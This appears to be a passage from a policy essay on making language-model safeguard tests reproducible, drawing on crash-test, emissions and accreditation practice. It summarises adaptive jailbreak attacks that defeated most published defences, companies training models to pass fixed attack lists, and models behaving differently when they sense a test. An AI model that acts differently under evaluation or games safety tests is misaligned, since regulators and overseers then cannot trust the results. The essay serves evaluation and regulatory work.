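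### Is a judge model an instrument?

The 1972 crash-test ruling required compliance to depend on instrument readings and not on "the subjective opinions of human beings". A regulator could argue that a judge model meets this condition. It is a program with no stake in the result, and another laboratory can run an exact copy if the developer releases the weights. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the judge as part of the measuring instrument, whether it is a program or a person. A company could reply that the program learned its standards from people's opinions, and that another equally qualified judge would have passed the model.

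Grynets and colleagues agree with the company. They rank judge models as the weakest of four kinds of evidence, below human annotation, and hold that a judge may advise but is "never an acceptance gate". They could be this strict because they had a better check, which was to run the translated code and compare the results with the original database. Safety testers can seldom run an equivalent check, because nobody should follow instructions for a weapon to see whether they work.

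A grader should be judged by whether the size of its error is known for the kind of thing it grades. Being a machine is probably the wrong test, since EPA's certified smoke inspectors seem better than the unspecified J963 dummy, despite the dummy's instruments. The judge models in these studies are closer to uncertified observers, because the size of their error isn't known in this way. If a grader's bias depends on whose product it is grading, the maker can fairly object to the results, even when the grader is a machine.

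Judge models also have no equivalent of EPA's light meter, which measured each training plume without relying on anyone's opinion. The only reference for harmfulness is a label that people have agreed on. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge the view that looking for consistent, objective measures here may be a mistake, because no set of rules will cover every case. That view goes too far for a regulator, which can adopt a convention, as NHTSA did when it set the target for a dummy's neck from the average of the necks it had tested. The regulator does have to write the convention down before a dispute arises.

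### What a calibrated grader would need

The starting point would be a set of reference answers, labelled by several people under a published definition with rules for partial compliance and useless answers. The answers should come from the kinds of models and attacks that the grader will face. If the labellers cannot agree on how to label an answer, it is better to record it as disputed than to force a verdict, because a grader cannot be wrong when there is no accepted correct label.

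The regulator would then set separate limits for missed harm and false alarms, because overall accuracy can hide large differences between the two. The limits should apply to each model and type of attack. If the law allowed 5% of attacks to succeed, a false alarm rate of 8% would be tolerable only if the laboratory knew that rate to within about one percentage point.

EPA's observers have to requalify every six months because people's judgment can drift. A judge model with fixed weights does not drift in that way, but the answers it grades change as new models write differently and testers invent new attacks. It therefore makes more sense to recheck the judge for each new model than at fixed intervals. A laboratory could also have people label a random sample of the test's answers to check the judge's grades, much as it certifies a dummy before and after a crash.

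A safety score is hard to reproduce if the judge, the language model that graded the answers, changes or becomes unavailable. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Google's Gemini Pro as judges, but the older one was withdrawn from the platform during the study. To defend its results, a laboratory would need its own copy of the judge's weights and the exact instructions and settings used. It would also need to measure how often server load changes the judge's verdicts.

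## Applying laboratory standards to language-model safety tests

Governments have started to write guidance on testing language models. A laboratory that follows it will avoid many common faults, such as unrecorded settings and unchecked judge models. But the guidance is voluntary, and most of it concerns what models can do rather than whether they refuse harmful requests.

### A draft and a finished report from NIST

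In January 2026, NIST released AI 800-2 as a draft, with comments due by 31 March. It covers automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a program can grade. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Under the draft, testers first decide what they want to know and choose a benchmark that measures it. They then design, run and debug the test. Finally, they analyse the results and make only claims the evidence supports.

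*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, reviews each practice in the draft. It quotes the draft's warning that the statistical analysis may leave out the effects of prompt format and test conditions, which can shift results at random or in one direction. The plus-or-minus figures from the 2024 joint pilot left out these effects. NIST does not seem to have published a final version of AI 800-2, but it has issued further drafts, including one in August for organisations that want to design their own assessments, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The newest, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until February 2027.

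NIST's finished report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, its performance on all questions of that kind.

The outcome of a case could depend on whether a rule covers only the requests on a test list or all harmful requests of that kind. Suppose a rule lets a model give harmful answers to at most 8% of requests. On a list of 200 requests, model A gives 12 harmful answers (6%) and model B gives 20 (10%), and both respond the same way every time. If the rule covers only that list, A passes and B fails, with no statistical uncertainty. If it covers all harmful requests of that kind, the 95% confidence intervals are about 3.5% to 10% for A and 6.6% to 15% for B. Both include 8%, so the test does not settle either case.

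NIST recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, a standard statistical method that few AI testers use. In its simplest form, if p is the chance that a model answers a question correctly,

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = the model's ability − the question's difficulty

The statistician uses many models' answers to estimate the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. NIST did this with 22 models on three benchmarks and got narrower confidence intervals than simple averages give. But the method requires extra assumptions, including that a single score can describe a model's ability. That assumption doesn't fit a model that refuses every request about weapons but helps with fraud very well, and a company that failed narrowly could challenge its result on those grounds.

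The method also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST compared two sets of problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models were fairly consistent on each word problem about small tables, but less consistent when judging whether logical arguments were valid. A regulator could more easily reproduce an individual failure on a table problem in court.

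### The international network's guide

The network behind the joint exercises now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members agreed early in 2026 that tests should be transparent and "in principle, repeatable", as UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports. In July they completed a guide for outside testers, International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It advises testers to:

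- split the questions into a handful for trying things out, 70% to 80% for tuning the prompts, and 20% to 30% for the final score, which they should not look at while tuning;
- check a judge model's verdicts against human ones on a representative sample;
- keep full logs from both the tested model and the judge, with the model version, provider, settings and exact version of the test code;
- run several trials of each question and report the uncertainty.

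The split matters because testers who tune their prompts on the same questions they report scores for will keep whatever happened to work on those questions, so the score will usually be too high. The guide also calls it best practice to preregister a test, which means having the experiments reviewed and approved before work on the model starts.

Testers should compare their early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large discrepancy, which is a good way to catch a badly configured server. But if a laboratory looks for mistakes only when its results differ from the developer's, its results will tend to drift towards the published scores.

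The guide excludes "safeguard or red-team testing", in which testers play the attacker, and specifically excludes automated refusal tests. It also doesn't cover agents or the interpretation of results. Its advice on logs, versions and graders would work just as well for measuring an attack success rate, but a safeguard tester would still need guidance on which attacks to use and how much effort to allow. That guidance may take a while, because the network will focus particularly on agents in its next work, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

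### What the law requires

The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate these models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

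A company can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result has internal validity if it is sound within the test, and external validity if it also holds outside the test.

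The code's glossary describes reproducibility as getting consistent results with the same data, code and conditions, so that others can check the work. In laboratory terms this is closer to repeatability, because nothing important has to change between tests. A company could probably meet this standard with a well-documented test even if another competent laboratory, writing its own software, would get a different result. In 2026, Singapore and South Korea used the same tasks, models and judge, but one agent's success rate still differed by 23 percentage points between the two countries' tests.

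American requirements are weaker. The federal government's tests of models' hacking abilities are voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists laws on outside evaluation that several states have passed. Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. California will officially recognise organisations that verify AI systems, but no company has to hire one. Connecticut will recognise up to five such organisations in a pilot, and companies they verify can use the verification as supporting evidence in civil cases. A safety test could therefore affect the outcome of a trial in Connecticut before anyone has measured how closely two laboratories' results on it agree.

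### Numerical limits and disputes

Kalkar and colleagues describe no American law that limits an attack success rate. The numbers in the American debate mostly concern harm. For example, a draft bill from Anthropic would let the government act on an imminent risk of events that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, a risk that no laboratory test can measure directly.

China has set numerical limits. In 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee published basic security requirements for generative AI services, and a national standard on the same subject followed in 2025. Under the 2024 document, an assessor draws at least 300 questions from a bank of questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The model may refuse no more than 5% of the questions drawn from a second bank of acceptable questions. The second limit stops a company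 from passing with a model that refuses everything.

The limit is clear, but the measurement behind it is less so. If the assessor uses 300 questions, a model that would refuse exactly 95% of the whole bank has about a 57% chance of passing. Two assessors who each draw their own 300 questions would disagree nearly half the time on whether it passes. Each provider also assembles its own bank, so two companies that both score 96% may have passed different tests. A separate national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model* (2025), covers metrics and methods for testing what models can understand and generate.

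The procedures for disputing a result are also limited. Under the EU's AI Act, a company can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before being fined, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. But the act doesn't provide for a second laboratory to repeat the test, or specify how large a difference between two laboratories' results would be normal.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a process closer to laboratory practice, in which a company would put its objections in writing and the evaluator would retest any corrections. If they still disagreed on a technical point, a panel of evaluators who had not worked on the case would review it, with funding set aside for such reviews. The iPhone dispute suggests this could help, because the second test, under a procedure both sides had accepted, narrowed the disagreement considerably. To repeat a language-model test,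 however, the panel would need someone to have kept the version of the model that was tested.

### Accreditation and proficiency tests

No accreditation body appears to have accredited a laboratory under ISO/IEC 17025 to test language models' safeguards. Kalkar and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that there were neither criteria nor institutions for accrediting or certifying AI evaluators. ISO/IEC 17025 is probably not the obstacle, because it allows a laboratory to validate its own method. An accreditation's scope lists the tests it covers. A useful entry for a safeguard test would name the type of model, the property measured, such as the refusal rate, and a numbered version of the method, which someone would first have to write and validate.

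ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems. This certification covers how a company organises its work and does not measure how often its model gives a harmful answer.

Taiwan has part of a laboratory testing system for language models. Taiwan News reports that the government's AI Evaluation Center has assessed 163 models on their command of traditional Chinese, their understanding of Taiwanese society and their alignment with Taiwan's values. In a transcript from the digital ministry, moda, Audrey Tang described a plan for the centre to specify test items that public and private testing laboratories would then apply. Specifying the items first is the right order, but the centre's three criteria are quite different from a jailbreak test.

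Proficiency tests do not seem to exist for safeguard testing either. Kalkar and colleagues want accredited organisers to run them for individual evaluators under ISO/IEC 17043. Where possible, they would hide the tests among an evaluator's ordinary work, as forensic laboratories sometimes do, so that the evaluator does not take special care over them.

A proficiency test for laboratories that test language models would not be hard to design. The organiser could measure an open model's attack success rate over many thousands of trials, use the result as the assigned value, and send every laboratory the same model file and written method. If the assigned value is 12% and the acceptable standard deviation is 2 points, a laboratory that reports 17% is 2.5 standard deviations above the assigned value and gets a warning. The organiser could also send a set of labelled answers to find out whether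 a poor score came from how the laboratory ran the attack or how it graded the answers.

Kalkar and colleagues also worry that evaluators have a reason to be lenient if developers can choose their own evaluators. They propose that companies pay into a common fund whose administrator picks and pays the evaluator. American toymakers choose their own laboratories, but the regulator can rely on accredited laboratories and can test the toys itself.

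### How ready each laboratory practice is

| Laboratory practice | Counterpart for a language model | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the tested item | A copy of the model's weights with a hash, plus its software and settings | Ready for open models; closed ones need the provider's cooperation |
| A published procedure | Test code with a version number, and full logs | Ready |
| Reference standards | Answers with agreed labels, for checking graders | Partly ready |
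| A pass rule fixed in advance | A preregistered limit, number of attempts and guard band | Easy, but rarely done |
| A round-robin test | Several laboratories testing one fixed model by one written method | Not ready |
| An uncertainty statement | An interval that covers requests, runs, graders and laboratories | Ready for requests and runs only |

Free software such as Inspect and Moonshot can already run tests and record the results. A regulator should still have at least one laboratory occasionally write its own test code, because an error in shared software affects everyone who uses it.

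Keeping a model is technically simple but commercially awkward, because a closed model's weights are among its developer's most valuable assets and few developers would want to hand them to a regulator. The developer could instead keep the copy itself, publish the hash, and be legally required to rerun the old model if a dispute arose. Kalkar and colleagues would limit any finding to the version tested. This makes the saved copy more important, because a result for one version is weak evidence about its replacement.

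A pass rule is easy to write down in advance, but it can still be a bad rule. Zhu and Zhang recommend a sequence borrowed from chemistry and factory inspection. Testers first measure the noise in a small pilot, then simulate how often the proposed rule would pass models of known quality, and only then fix the pass mark. Simulating China's 95% limit this way would have shown how often two assessors would disagree about a borderline model.

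Some government testers now publish their uncertainty. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), for example, includes 95% confidence intervals in a chart of how well models exploit software flaws. Intervals for language-model tests usually cover only the choice of questions and the variation between runs. Suppose those contribute a standard uncertainty of 1.7 percentage points, grading errors contribute 2, and differences between laboratories contribute 3. If these sources are independent, the combined uncertainty is the square root of 1.7² + 2² + 3², or about 4.0 points. A laboratory that published 1.7 would be reporting less than half the combined uncertainty. Calculating the full figure requires a round-robin test to measure the differences between laboratories.

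### Is the measurement just immature?

The Princeton researchers believe safety engineering already has much of what AI testing lacks. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* draws on a study by Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, who tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. They borrowed from standards for aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and industrial machinery, and measured consistency, robustness, predictability and the severity of failures separately from accuracy. Aircraft systems must meet set reliability targets before they enter service, and the comment suggests using similar thresholds to decide whether to deploy an AI system.

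*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) also calls for better metrology, the science of measurement, to make assessments of AI risk precise and repeatable. More than 100 researchers and officials took part in the conference behind it. The document says this would benefit companies too, because less uncertainty reduces the need for large safety margins. Carmakers, for example, aim well below the injury limits partly because crash results vary.

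The history of the crash-test dummy is the best evidence for this view. NHTSA published detailed specifications the year after it lost in court, and the abdomen of its newest dummy gives far more consistent readings than it did in early copies. Similarly, in language-model testing, Singapore's score in the 2024 pilot rose by 6.3 points after the institutes found the faults in its set-up. In the Princeton study, removing tasks with known grading errors improved the predictability scores of almost every agent.

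In crash tests, however, the dummy varied while the car stayed the same. With language models, much of the variation is in the product being tested. The Princeton researchers found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only slightly. Better instruments can measure that inconsistency but not remove it. A regulator could limit it, for example by requiring a model to refuse the same request in at least 99 of 100 attempts.

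Another difficulty is that developers replace language models within months, whereas NHTSA has spent many years on its latest dummies. Round-robin results can still be useful after a model is replaced, because they mainly measure a method, which can outlast the models. But testers need to check a judge model's error rates for each new model.

### An attacker who adapts

People who attack language models look for weak points in the defences, which a crash-test barrier cannot do. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tuned attacks to each of 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. The tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The earlier figures could have been perfectly reproducible, but they measured performance against attackers who had not adapted to the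 defences.

On this view, laboratory discipline cannot make a jailbreak score a measure of safety, because the score depends on the attacker's skill, budget and knowledge of the defence, all of which grow after the test. Once a regulator publishes a fixed list of attacks, companies will train their models to resist those attacks, and the score will improve whether or not the models become harder to attack in other ways.

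The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that language models may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test, even if they do not mention it. Members of the vacuum-cleaner working group had a similar worry about machines that could detect the test. Engineers can inspect a vacuum cleaner for a hidden sensor, but testers do not yet have a reliable way to tell whether a language model has recognized a test without saying so.

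I find the argument convincing against one kind of rule and weak against another.

The argument is convincing against a rule that says a model must be safe from attack. No laboratory can hold all future attackers fixed, so such a rule gives it nothing definite to measure. The argument is much weaker against a rule that limits the success rate of named attacks with a stated budget. Burglary-resistant safes are already tested in a similar way. UL, an American testing company, rates a safe TL-15 if its door withstands a skilled crew with common tools for 15 minutes of working time. The rating doesn't guarantee that nobody will ever open the safe, but buyers can still use it to compare safes. However, the results of Nasr, Carlini and colleagues suggest that a language model's rating could become out of date much faster than a safe's.

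### Secret questions and the right to repeat a test

Keeping the questions secret makes it harder to train a model for the test. Song and colleagues want test materials kept secure for this reason. NIST has started a programme called AITE that tests models inside a closed system, on data their developers have not seen. Bordoloi (2026), in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*, reports that it begins with image analysis, so it does not yet cover safeguards. Some questions are also dangerous to publish. Canada's AI safety institute, in a paper that UK AISI summarises, argues for maximum transparency about methods but would withhold details such as working jailbreaks and data on biological weapons.

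A company that fails a secret test can't repeat it or check whether the requests were harmful. Being unable to check the requests is a serious problem, because Chouldechova and colleagues found only one clear violation among ten requests in a published test category. American courts would probably be unsympathetic to a regulator that used a secret test, since in 1972 and 1998 they sided with carmakers that could not tell how the agency would run its test.

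The conflict is less severe if the regulator publishes its method but keeps some of the questions secret. EPA's trainee smoke inspectors know how the machine makes plumes and how large an error they are allowed, but not the opacity of the next plume. A regulator could likewise publish its definition of harm, its attacks, its grader and a randomly chosen half of a large bank of requests, and keep the other half secret. Companies could then practise on requests of the same kind as those in the test.

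Comparing results on the public and secret halves of the test would also expose a company that had trained its model only for the public requests. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of 500 public requests and 9% of 500 secret ones. The difference of 7 points has a standard error of about 1.4, so chance alone would be very unlikely to produce it.

A regulator could protect a company that fails the test in several ways. It could publish a hash of the secret list before the test, which would prove afterwards that nobody had swapped the questions. A neutral laboratory could repeat the test under a duty of confidentiality. If the questions are safe to reveal, the regulator could show the company everything and then retire them. This uses up questions quickly, so it would suit a rule that produced few disputes. None of these measures gives the company quite what Chrysler had in the seat-belt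 dispute, when it repeated the disputed test itself and saw its own anchorages fail.

### A narrow test to enforce and a broad one for evidence

A regulator can use both fixed and adaptive tests. It could fine a company only for failing a narrow, published test, and treat whatever open-ended testers discover as evidence. Kalkar and colleagues support part of this. They want reports to separate the results of tests planned in advance from the findings of further exploration. They would also enforce only the criteria that evaluators can already measure reliably, and add others as the methods improve.

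Product regulators already work in a similar way. In the 1973 cement case, Judge Leventhal distinguished between using smoke readings to spot possible violations and using them as a legal limit. NHTSA can order a recall when a car fails a standard or has a safety defect, and it can argue that a defect exists using evidence from outside the standard tests. For a language model, a new jailbreak found by an outside tester could lead to an investigation or a warning to users, and the regulator could add it to the next version of the fixed test. The jailbreak would not by itself prove that the company had failed the current version.

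The main objection is that the fixed test would cover the least important part of the problem. Companies would focus on the part that carries fines, and the public might take a pass as proof of safety. A narrow test would still be useful, because it would catch a developer that had barely tried, and people keep using old attacks after researchers have moved on to better ones. But the regulator would have to update it far more often than NHTSA updates its dummies. A new jacket for the small female dummy took more than ten years to become law, and a list of jailbreaks that old would be useless.
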